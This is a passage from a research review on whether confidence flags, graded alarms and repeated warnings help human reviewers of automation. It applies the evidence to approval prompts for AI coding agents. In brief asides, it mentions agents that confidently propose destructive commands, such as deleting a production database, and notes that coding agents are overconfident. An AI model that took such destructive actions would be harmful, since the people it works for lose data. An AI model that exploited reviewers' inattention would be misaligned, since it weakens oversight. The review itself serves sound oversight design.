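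A follow-up with 49 drivers, *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (2019), added a soft tone when the displayed state of the car's sensors changed, which should make changes harder to miss. But the researchers coded where drivers looked only during and just after handovers, so the gaze data don't show whether drivers looked at the display during the long stretches of automated driving in between.

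Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, placed a strip of LEDs directly above a tablet on which 20 people were checking sums and memorising letters. The strip shifted gradually between red and green to show how reliable the automated car was. In interviews afterwards, 70% said they had found the shades hard to tell apart and had seen only red, yellow or green. They blamed the tablet task, which took most of their attention. One called the strip "non-noticeable", and another said that if they had to move their eyes anyway, it was easier to look at the road.

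These comments fit the SEEV model well, but they are recollections, and nobody measured where the participants had looked. Participants also had reason to discount the strip, because for long stretches its colour was unrelated to how well the car was driving, and it changed every second, which some found confusing. All 20 nevertheless said that automated systems should communicate their reliability, so asking for a reliability display is apparently weak evidence that people will look at one.

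### A health bar for a robot

Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Health Indicator*, asked eight people to guide a simulated search-and-rescue robot that faced obstacles, uneven ground and sensor noise. The robot could navigate by itself, or the operator could take over with a joystick. On an adjacent screen, operators also had to judge whether pairs of rotated three-dimensional objects were the same. They were told to prioritize the robot.

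Each person did the task once with a health bar and once without. The bar used a number from 0 to 1 to summarise how badly conditions were degrading the robot's performance, and it faded from green to amber to red as the number fell. Ramesh and colleagues counted the robot as unhealthy whenever the number was below 0.7.

| Measure | With health bar | Without health bar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control, share of the time the robot was unhealthy | 64.6% | 45.2% | 0.02 |
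| Manual control, share of the whole run | 49.1% | 39.8% | 0.08 |
| Share of the run during which the robot was unhealthy | 61.9% | 78.0% | 0.17 |
| Time to complete the course | 174.4 | 175.3 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy on the object task | 90.1% | 94.6% | 0.02 |

With the bar displayed, operators took over more of the time when the robot was in trouble, but they judged the objects less accurately. This suggests that they looked at the bar and acted on it, and that doing so took some attention away from judging the objects. In a questionnaire, they rated their mental demand almost identically with and without the bar (80.6 and 80.0 out of 100), so a designer who relied only on workload ratings would have missed the drop in accuracy.

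These figures don't deserve much weight. Ramesh and colleagues ran 13 significance tests on eight people. If the bar had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 49% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The two conditions also used different arenas, so the layout could have contributed to the differences. Without an eye tracker, the researchers could only infer that people looked at the bar. The study does count against the strongest form of the neglect claim, that people with a demanding second task get nothing from a reliability display. But the second task was equally hard in both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether operators would have used the bar more with less to do. Some asked for a bar that would shake, blink or make a sound when health was low, which suggests that they didn't think its colour alone would always catch their attention.

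### Workload and the monitoring of automation

Most experiments that vary workload record how people monitor the automated task itself, without a display of its reliability. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people watch several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time, under both low and high workload. Participants detected fewer of the automation's failures when workload was high. They also failed to notice the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms.

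An operator following expectancy would look most at the display that was 70% reliable, since it failed most often. Eye tracking showed that participants instead divided their attention about equally among all three displays throughout the experiment. Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, in which people form one general impression of a set of automated tools and apply it to each of them. Participants had to discover the differences in reliability for themselves, so the finding isn't evidence that people ignore reliability displays. If anything, it supports showing reliability explicitly, although it can't establish that busy people would look.

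People sometimes adjust where they look according to how reliable a system is. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012) gave 65 engineering students a simulated flight task in which they had to keep a cursor on target, manage fuel and watch four engine gauges for malfunctions. Four of the five groups had an alarm to help them monitor the gauges, which caught between 68.75% and 93.75% of malfunctions, depending on the group.

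The groups with the two most reliable alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges, and this stayed stable over three ten-minute blocks. The group with the least reliable alarm looked at them about as much as the group with no alarm, and looked more as time went on. This helped it keep detecting malfunctions, but drew its attention away from the cursor task, where it lost its early lead over the other groups.

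Students with the less reliable alarms estimated their reliability accurately. Those with the two best alarms underestimated it, putting the 93.75% alarm at about 87%. Even so, students with that alarm caught only 51% of the malfunctions it missed, while students with the worst alarm caught 75% of those theirs missed. That difference was not statistically significant, and the best alarm missed just three malfunctions per person. *Near-Perfect Automation* tested a more extreme case, with three search feeds that made only two errors in 40 minutes, one miss and one false alarm. Of 73 participants, 34% correctly identified the miss.

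Gaze patterns may have differed between the studies by Foroughi and by Onnasch and colleagues because people supervised different numbers of systems. Each student in the Onnasch study learned how one alarm behaved, while Foroughi's participants had to tell three apart. Someone running several agents at once is closer to the position of Foroughi's participants, and might well treat a dependable agent and an error-prone one alike.

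Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation*, describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues that provides the most direct link between workload and gaze. When keeping a cursor on target became harder, people looked less often at a monitoring task that an automated system was helping them with, and they trusted that system less. They may have had no attention to spare, or they may have decided that the cursor mattered more. Sato tested the second explanation by telling some people to put the cursor first and others to treat every task equally, and concluded from differences in trust that priorities alter the effect of load. The distinction matters for reliability displays because better instructions could change an operator's priorities but would do little for an overloaded operator.

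### How far the neglect claim holds

Set side by side, the designs show why the claim remains unsettled.

| Study | Reliability display | Gaze | Workload varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunze and colleagues | Heartbeat | Recorded at the display | No |
| Gerber and colleagues | Coloured bars | Recorded at the video beside it | No |
| Large and colleagues, six drivers | Health bar | Coded from video | No, drivers chose their activities |
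| Faltaous and colleagues | LED strip | Not reported, interviews only | No |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Health bar | Not recorded | No |
| Foroughi and colleagues | None | Recorded at the automated tasks | Yes |
| Onnasch and colleagues | None | Recorded at all tasks | No |
| Karpinsky and colleagues, as Sato reports | None | Recorded at the automated task | Yes |

No study reviewed here varied workload while recording how much operators looked at a reliability display. Busy people can overlook a separate display, and they look less at automation when another task gets harder. Operators under high workload therefore probably neglect reliability displays, but this is an inference. Not all of them do, since drivers with a demanding second task in the heartbeat study looked at the display regularly, and did so more when uncertainty rose.

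Where the information appears probably matters considerably. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on displays that reveal what an automated system is doing and why. These displays generally helped, and they didn't add to mental workload when people were supervising a system or responding to its proposals. The effects varied with the task and how fully designers had built the information into the main display. Responding to proposals resembles answering approval prompts, but the review covers much more than confidence, and better performance doesn't show which part of a display people looked at.

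A confidence flag on an approval prompt has two advantages over a gauge in the corner. It sits beside the action the reviewer has to judge, so looking at it takes almost no effort, and it arrives with a prompt that interrupts the agent's work. In Gerber's experiment, interruptions changed where people looked when the bars alone didn't. Graded alarms, which have several levels of urgency, also interrupt the operator rather than relying on the operator to check them.

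But the drivers could not dismiss the interruption. The video stayed hidden until the car's uncertainty fell, so they had little to look at except the road. A reviewer can clear an approval prompt with one keypress and return to other work without reading the flag, and may be more likely to do so after many prompts. If the flag is a percentage that appears on every prompt and is nearly always high, then under the SEEV model the reviewer has little reason to look at it. A mark that appears only on doubtful actions would stand out more, but none of the gaze studies here tested either version on an approval prompt.

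## How confidence cues change decisions once they are seen

A low-confidence flag could prompt reviewers to look more closely at an action and so get better at telling which actions to refuse (higher sensitivity), or it could only make them more likely to refuse (a shift in response bias).

A change in bias can still be useful. If flagged actions are wrong more often than the rest, a reviewer who refuses more of the flagged ones and fewer of the others will make fewer errors overall, even without getting better at judging individual actions. The benefit depends on how well the flag predicts errors and how much the reviewer's bias shifts in response to it. The experiments that measured this used recommendations about vehicles, simulated alarms and ambiguous pictures, so applying their results to approval prompts is an inference.

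### More suspicion, no better judgement

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An automated recommender compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and ease of detection, then proposed one. It was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept the proposal or pick the other vehicle. After each mission, they learned whether they and the recommender had been right.

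For 67 of the students, each proposal also carried the label "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being correct. The labels were accurate, since in every 100 missions, 5 of the 50 highly confident proposals and 20 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were wrong.

| | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
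| Students without labels | 73% | 12% | 1.99 | 0.31 |
| Students with labels, all missions | 72% | 11% | 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Somewhat confident proposals only | 74% | 13% | 1.87 | 0.23 |
| Highly confident proposals only | 64% | 9% | 1.80 | 0.53 |

A positive c means a leaning towards approval, which reverses the paper's sign convention. The labels made no difference overall, but students clearly used them, since they leaned towards approval much more when the recommender was highly confident. Their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two labels. Correct decisions took an average of 12.0 seconds when confidence was lower and 10.3 seconds when it was higher, but the extra time didn't make students better at spotting the recommender's mistakes.

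Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the two labels cancelled out because each appeared on half the missions. That is part of the explanation, but a bias that follows an accurate label should reduce errors even when the labels are equally common. If both kinds of error are equally costly and the two bell curves of evidence have the same width, the value of c that minimizes errors is

c = ln(share acceptable ÷ share wrong) ÷ d′

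With a d′ of about 1.85, this gives an ideal leaning of 0.22 for the somewhat confident proposals and 1.19 for the highly confident ones. The students' leaning was almost exactly right when the recommender was doubtful. When it was confident, they moved less than halfway to the ideal and kept refusing too many good proposals. These figures are rough because each student saw only ten highly confident proposals that were wrong.

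The labels also could not have helped much. A reviewer with the same d′ and an ideal bias would make about 14 errors per 100 missions without labels and 12 with them. Students with labels made about 15. The ideal reviewer would catch only about 40% of the recommender's confident mistakes, which is sensible when a missed mistake does no more harm than a needless refusal, but would be a poor policy for an agent that might confidently delete a production database.

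*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reviews other experiments in which people's bias also shifted in the direction of an aid's advice, but by less than the ideal amount. Bartlett and McCarley warn that such a shift does not by itself show that people are weighing the evidence against a moving threshold, because anyone who tends to agree with an aid will show one.

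Showing the recommender's reasoning helped more than showing its confidence. On half of the missions, the students in Tatasciore's study could see which weather and terrain factors the recommender had counted and how much each had changed its scores. A mistake showed up as a missing symbol or a wrong number. Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 because the students accepted more good proposals, but the catch rate barely changed. Seeing the reasoning didn't make the confidence labels more useful. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared advice that was 65% and 90% reliable in a similar task with 193 people. People wrongly refused good advice more often when the system was less reliable. Showing fuller reasoning removed that difference, but it didn't reduce the tendency to accept bad advice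 from the more reliable system.

### Graded alarms under heavy workload

Tatasciore's students had no other tasks to do. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) gave 30 students several tasks at once and found a large benefit from a graded alarm whose levels showed how likely a real fault was.

The students kept a cursor on target and managed fuel on one screen. Alarms about two engines came from a second screen, at a right angle to the first. Students could ignore an alarm or press a key to see the engines' oil temperature and pressure, then either correct the fault or cancel. Each 30-minute session had 100 alarms, of which 18 were real faults. In one session every alarm looked and sounded the same. In the other, the system split the same number of alarms into two levels:

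| Alarm level | Alarms | Real faults | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow "WARNING", low tone | 84 | 4 | 5% |
| Red "DANGER", high tone | 16 | 14 | 88% |

The experimenters told students these predictive values beforehand. With the plain alarm, students couldn't tell true alarms from false ones until they opened the engine readings, so they answered both at similar rates (56% of true alarms and 54% of false ones). With the graded alarm, they answered 80% of true alarms and 27% of false ones.

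Students answered 40% of alarms under the heavier workload and 51% under the lighter one. But the graded alarm's advantage on true alarms was greater when workload was high. This is the main counterexample to the claim that busy people neglect information about reliability. The alarm's design probably matters, because students could hear it while looking elsewhere. The red alarm was also more striking than the yellow one, which alone could have attracted some responses, though Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier research in which an alarm's predictive value outweighed its apparent urgency.

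The benefit came with a drawback, because 4 of the 18 real faults carried the low level. Bustamante and Bliss do not report how often students answered each level, but we can estimate it from the totals. If students couldn't tell true from false alarms within a level, they must have answered about 96% of the red alarms and 25% of the yellow ones. These rates also match the 37% of all alarms that students answered.

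| Real faults per session | Total | Answered with plain alarm | Answered with graded alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red level | 14 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Yellow level | 4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| All | 18 | 10.1 | 14.4 |

Students using the graded alarm missed far fewer faults in total. They left fewer than four unanswered, and about three of those were yellow, meaning the system had rated a fault unlikely. In an approval prompt, the counterpart to these missed faults would be a destructive command in which the agent has high confidence, such as the deletion of remote branches described earlier.

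The scoring made it reasonable to skip yellow alarms. A student who opened a true alarm and corrected the fault ended up 6 points ahead of one who ignored it. Opening a false alarm and cancelling left a student 1 point behind. An alarm was therefore worth opening if its chance of being true was above one in seven, or about 14%. Red alarms were well above that threshold and yellow ones were well below it. Plain alarms were just above it, at 18%, so students should have opened all of them, but they opened about half.

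If the gain from catching a fault had been more than 20 points instead of 6, the yellow alarms would have been worth opening too. The graded alarm would then have caused serious errors by encouraging students to skip them. Similarly, a flag that directs attention well when an agent's mistakes are minor can do harm when an unflagged mistake is very serious.

In this experiment, answering an alarm meant only opening the engine readings. This corresponds to a reviewer opening the details of an action, which doesn't guarantee that they will decide correctly.

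### How many faults carry the highest level

A graded alarm doesn't always reduce missed faults. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students order chemicals, a task that involved subtracting three-digit numbers, while an alarm system checked containers for defects. When an alert appeared, students had five seconds to repair the container or let it pass, and they couldn't check whether the alert was true.

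Each student used a plain alarm or a graded one with two or three levels. All three systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, and 43% of them were true.

| System | Level | Predictive value | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

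Students using either graded alarm made fewer unnecessary repairs than those using the plain alarm, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many faults they missed.

The difference from Bustamante and Bliss's result probably lies in how the systems distributed real faults between levels. In both experiments, people answered nearly every alarm at the highest level and few at the lowest. With two levels, the share of faults they answer is

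s × h + (1 − s) × l

where s is the share of faults that carry the high level, and h and l are the response rates to the high and low levels. In Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, s was 14/18, or 78%, and the share of faults answered rose from 56% to 80%. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, only about 14 of the 29 faults that set off an alert carried the red level, so s was 48%. The formula then gives about 60%, against 56% for the plain alarm, which is too small a gain for 44 students to reveal.

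For approval prompts, s would be the share of bad actions that the agent flags as doubtful. If the agent's confidence barely separates good actions from bad, many bad actions will go unflagged, and reviewers who trust the flag will scrutinize those actions less than they did before. Such a flag can therefore lower the catch rate even if reviewers notice it and respond sensibly.

More levels helped a little. Students with three levels made the fewest wrong decisions overall, though they did not differ significantly from students with two levels in unnecessary repairs or missed faults. They treated yellow alerts almost as if the light were green, and responded to most of the amber and red ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that students had mentally reduced the system to a plain alarm with a higher threshold. If so, an alarm that stayed silent on the yellow cases might have worked as well.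 It would have sounded 34 times and been right about two-thirds of the time.

Wiczorek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) that used the same kind of task and the same predictive values for the plain and two-level alarms. People answered about 70% of plain alarms, 99% of red ones and 31% of yellow ones. The two-level alarm also improved their performance on the ordering task, which the later experiment did not find. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that users of the plain alarm answered more alerts in the earlier experiment than in the later one, so the two-level alarm could save more wasted effort.

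### Why the experiments disagree

The most important difference seems to be what each confidence level implies a person should do. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter had pilots use a decision aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft in flight. Some pilots saw continual updates on the aid's confidence, while others knew only its overall reliability. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, pilots who saw the updates were less prone to automation bias. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low.

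Many of these pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice. They lost some good advice this way, but rejection was right three times out of four on average. The same strategy would have failed in Tatasciore's experiment, where "somewhat confident" proposals were right 60% of the time, so rejecting them all would have been right only 40% of the time. A low-confidence cue can work as an instruction to refuse when the cases it marks are usually wrong. If most of them are still right, people have to examine each one, and the cue doesn't help them do that.

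Weak separation between levels can also explain why Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no general benefit from a graded alarm. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on course to pass too close. The graded alarm added a middle level for cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Its highest level was hardly more informative than the plain alarm:

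| | Plain alarm, share true | Graded alarm, highest level | Graded alarm, middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 78% | 81% | 48% |
| Experiment 2, more false alarms | 72% | 71% | 50% |

Pilots using the graded alarm therefore had an extra signal to interpret. It marked the cases that were hardest to judge, where an alarm was about as likely to be true as false. In the first experiment, pilots kept the cursor on target less accurately with the graded alarm than with the plain one.

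Calibration also affects whether confidence cues help. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to classify noisy photographs, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. One group saw only the classifier's top choice, and another saw its confidence in each category as shades of green. Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate classifier. With the least accurate one, it lowered the odds by 23% and made people more likely to change their original answer.

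The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its confidence misled people. They can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy, because the two varied together. The shading also revealed the classifier's second and third choices, which a single confidence value would not. Still, the result is a warning for agent developers, given how overconfident Kaddour and colleagues found coding agents to be.

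Changing how an aid expresses its confidence seems to matter much less. In their 2017 experiments, Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave either an answer alone or an answer with an estimate of how strong the evidence was. People performed about equally well with both, and their performance was closest to the two least efficient of the seven strategies the researchers modelled.

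One inefficient strategy in the comparison is to settle every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. If someone is right 75% of the time alone, and their errors are independent of the aid's, this strategy would make them right 84% of the time. Always copying the aid would give 93%, and the best possible combination of their own evidence with the aid's would give about 95%. Graded advice from an aid this good can therefore add at most about two percentage points over copying it, while combining the two judgements poorly loses far more.

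In a follow-up, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) presented the aid's cues as raw values, likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and verbal expressions of confidence, and people performed similarly with all of them. The aid's accuracy makes a clearer difference. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, they report that aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved people's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart.

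Another explanation for the disagreement, offered by Tatasciore and colleagues, is that people may depend more on confidence cues when other tasks leave them little time to verify advice. The students in their study could work out the right answer from information on the screen. They chose correctly 82% to 84% of the time in practice missions without the recommender, so even the recommender added little. Bustamante and Bliss's students, by contrast, had to turn away from a demanding task to learn whether an alarm was true, so a signal showing which alarms to check saved them a good deal of effort.

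This explanation fits those two experiments but not all the evidence. Wickens and Colcombe cite Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), who found that a graded alarm helped people with the alarm task when a concurrent tracking task was difficult. But Wickens and Colcombe found the reverse when they varied tracking difficulty in their own experiments. In the first, the graded alarm made pilots respond faster to conflicts when tracking was easy and more slowly when it was hard. In the second, it reduced pilots' sensitivity when tracking was hard. A heavy workload may make a cue more useful if it clearly separates urgent cases from the rest, but may also make an ambiguous middle level more of a burden.

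The effect of making verification harder is also uncertain. If people use confidence cues to decide what to check, the cues should help more when checking is harder. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, made alarms harder to check and found no advantage for graded alarms over plain ones. People may check less with either kind of alarm when checking is harder. No experiment here varied validity, the number of levels, workload and the difficulty of checking together, so their relative importance remains unknown.

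### Trust without better reliance

People may trust a system more when it displays its confidence, even if their decisions don't improve. Wolff (2022), in *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which some people saw a robot's confidence but no explanation of its reasoning. They still felt that they understood how it made decisions.

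Wolff's own experiment is weaker evidence than its abstract suggests. In a simulated search-and-rescue game, 66 volunteers guided a robot through a damaged building. For each victim, the robot recommended a medical evacuation, an emergency team, a first-aid kit or no action, and the volunteer decided what to do. A trained experimenter secretly controlled the robot. Its recommendations were right 70% of the time, and volunteers knew this figure in advance.

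Mean trust on a seven-point scale was 5.34 with confidence values and 5.20 without them in the first mission, and 5.14 with them and 5.09 without them in the second. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), though Wolff writes in the abstract that trust was higher with confidence values. Reliance, measured as the share of recommendations that volunteers followed, was between 70% and 72% in every condition.

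The order of the missions makes even the small difference in trust hard to interpret. According to Wolff's description of the method, everyone received confidence values in the second mission only, but the results include averages with and without them for both missions. If the values always came second, their effect can't be separated from the effects of practice, of a second mission that turned out to be harder, and of volunteers being told that it used a different model of robot. Any of these could have raised or lowered trust. Trust was lower in the second mission overall, so the extra difficulty could have hidden a benefit from the confidence values. If different volunteers received the values in different missions, comparing people within the same mission avoids these problems, but leaves only the small differences above.

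An unplanned comparison suggests that presentation may affect trust. Among people who received confidence values, trust averaged 5.55 when the robot communicated with graphics and 4.82 when it used text. Trust was higher, at 5.56, among people who received text without confidence values. Wolff suggests that reading text may have added to people's workload, but an unplanned result from a study this small needs replication.

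The experiment couldn't show whether a useful confidence cue improves reliance, whatever the order of the missions. The confidence values averaged 70%, but Wolff assigned them to victims at random, so recommendations with high values were no more likely to be right than those with low ones. The best response was to ignore the values, so volunteers whose decisions didn't change may have behaved sensibly.

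The measure of reliance also fails to show whether volunteers judged the recommendations well. Wolff treats 70% agreement as appropriate because the robot was right 70% of the time, but a volunteer can agree that often without any good judgement. Suppose the robot makes 20 recommendations, of which 14 are right, and two volunteers each follow 14, giving both a reliance score of 70%. The first follows exactly the 14 that are right, for a catch rate of 100% and a false refusal rate of zero. The second chooses 14 at random and, on average, catches only 30% of the wrong recommendations and refuses 30% of the right ones, which means a sensitivity of zero.

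## Why repeated warnings stop being read

A reviewer who uses a confidence flag sensibly on the first prompt may have stopped reading it by the two-hundredth. Hospitals and software companies have long had the same problem with their warnings, and people in both fields tend to call it fatigue. That word covers at least four causes, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

Habituation comes from repetition alone, so it can affect even an accurate warning. Learned distrust, or the cry-wolf effect, comes from false alarms. Overload occurs when warnings arrive faster than a person can consider them. A person may also decide, perhaps correctly, that reading a warning isn't worth the time.

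| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention returns, at least partly, after a break or when the warning looks different, although its predictive value hasn't changed. |
| Learned distrust | Responses fall after a run of false warnings, but not after an equally long run of true ones. |
| Overload | Responses fall when many warnings arrive together and recover as soon as fewer do. |
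| Reasonable decision | Responses rise when a miss becomes more costly or reading becomes quicker, and people mostly skip warnings that don't matter. |

Several causes can operate at once. Someone who knows how often the warnings are false has learned to distrust them and also has a good reason to skip the next one. But a doctor may believe an alert about a drug interaction and still skip it because the interaction is trivial. The usual statistic, the share of warnings that people dismiss, doesn't show which of the four causes was responsible.

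### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Electronic health records interrupt clinicians with alerts, for example when two prescribed drugs interact. The clinician can accept the alert or override it by dismissing it and going ahead. A 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, gives override rates of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87% for drug-interaction alerts. The range dates back to at least 2006, when van der Sijs and colleagues included it in a review.

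Some newer figures are near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. But in a sample of 46,212 medication alerts described in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, physicians overrode only 22% to 29%, depending on the type of visit.

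In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate overload from desensitization, their term for a decline in response to the same alert over time. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records held 326,203 drug alerts and about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

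For each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit, their acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 20% to 14%. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference.

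Ancker and colleagues conclude that workload in itself had no effect, but they measured it by annual visits, which reflect how much someone worked rather than how many demands they faced when an alert appeared. The records contained nothing about interruptions or time pressure. The study is therefore weak evidence about the moment-to-moment workload that matters for someone supervising an agent.

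The 30% drop may also reflect limited time to act more than reduced attention. Clinicians typically received about three reminders per visit. If a fourth lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, the number accepted per visit falls by only about 7%, because 4/3 × 0.7 is 0.93. Clinicians may have had time to act on a roughly fixed number of reminders, however many appeared. The analysis also compared different clinicians, so differences between their patients could account for some of the pattern. Across earlier studies, van der Sijs and colleagues had found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

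To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for people over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly before declining, and the other three showed no clear pattern. However, in a study by Embi and Leonard that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

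Later writers have again blurred the distinction between overload and desensitization. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review from July 2026, treats alert fatigue as a single construct. It credits Ancker and colleagues with a model in which frequent alerts push clinicians from analytical to heuristic thinking, but their 2017 study tested overload and desensitization separately and found support only for overload.

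### False alarms and sensible dismissals

Prescribers often have good reason to override an alert. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit. In the rest, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert wasn't relevant. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts that the system classed as very severe, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases.

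Still, dismissing alerts wholesale means missing some that matter. In the study of older patients, the doctor had not acted on the one alert in eleven that justified action.

Clinicians' explanations for dismissing alerts often sound like decisions about time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant described opening a patient's record for a specific purpose and dismissing an alert about something else. Another said that the hospital's alerts were too poor to rely on, so they caused no fatigue. This participant had learned to distrust the alerts, and changing their colour or taking a week off would do little to reduce that distrust.

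The effects of frequent false alarms are harder to assign to one cause, because they are both numerous and usually wrong. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient's decline, and sometimes turned them off.

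Acceptance of repeated alerts doesn't always decline. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on an alert for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted about 96% when the patient had no previous record of such a painkiller and 40% when there was one, so they were distinguishing between cases. The alert appeared only about 600 times in its busiest year, and each one was based on the patient's own test result. The yearly figures don't track individual clinicians, so some could have habituated while newcomers kept the average up.

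Removing useless alerts lowers the override rate even if nobody pays more attention. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the hospital had removed 50 of every 100 alerts, all of which pharmacists had been overriding. If they read the remaining 50 no more carefully than before, they would still override 43 of them, or 86%.

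### Habituation in the scanner and on the phone

Researchers have isolated habituation more successfully with security warnings, by keeping a warning's meaning constant while changing its appearance. They call these changing warnings polymorphic. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning.

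Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, extended this to five consecutive days. Each day, fifteen people spent about half an hour in a scanner while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 20 unchanging warnings and 20 polymorphic ones, whose appearance varied through an added symbol, a red background or one of two animations. Each warning appeared four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software.

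Participants' eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition of a warning reduced the number of these fixations by about 0.25, or roughly 0.75 over four viewings. Overnight, participants regained 0.37, about half of what they had lost. The brain scans showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days but no significant recovery on the fifth. A night away from a warning therefore helps, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

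Eye fixations on polymorphic warnings, which change in appearance, declined about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly across days than fixations on static warnings. They did not recover more overnight. These results concern only attention, because the only decision participants made was how severe each warning seemed.

Vance and colleagues then ran a field experiment to see whether people's decisions changed as well. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. The apps came from a store secretly run by the researchers, and the store listed the permissions each app requested before the student installed it. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or recording from the microphone at any time. The students saw fewer than five permission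 warnings a day on average, and 37% of these included a forbidden permission.

The catch rate fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only from 87% to 76% among those with polymorphic warnings, which changed in appearance. The polymorphic warnings used 16 designs, switching to a new set of four every four days. Students' odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high just after a break of a day or more as at other times, though this result was barely significant on a one-sided test.

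Nothing bad happened to students who installed risky apps, so they could have learned to distrust the warnings. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that both groups had the same experience and caution fell much further in the group whose warnings always looked the same. Distrust alone can't explain why changing the warnings' appearance prevented 21 points of a 32-point fall. The remaining 11 points could reflect habituation, distrust, or a decision that following the instructions wasn't worth the effort. The analysis also left out the safe apps, so it can't show whether students became worse at spotting forbidden permissions or just more inclined to install.

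### Carry-over from routine notices

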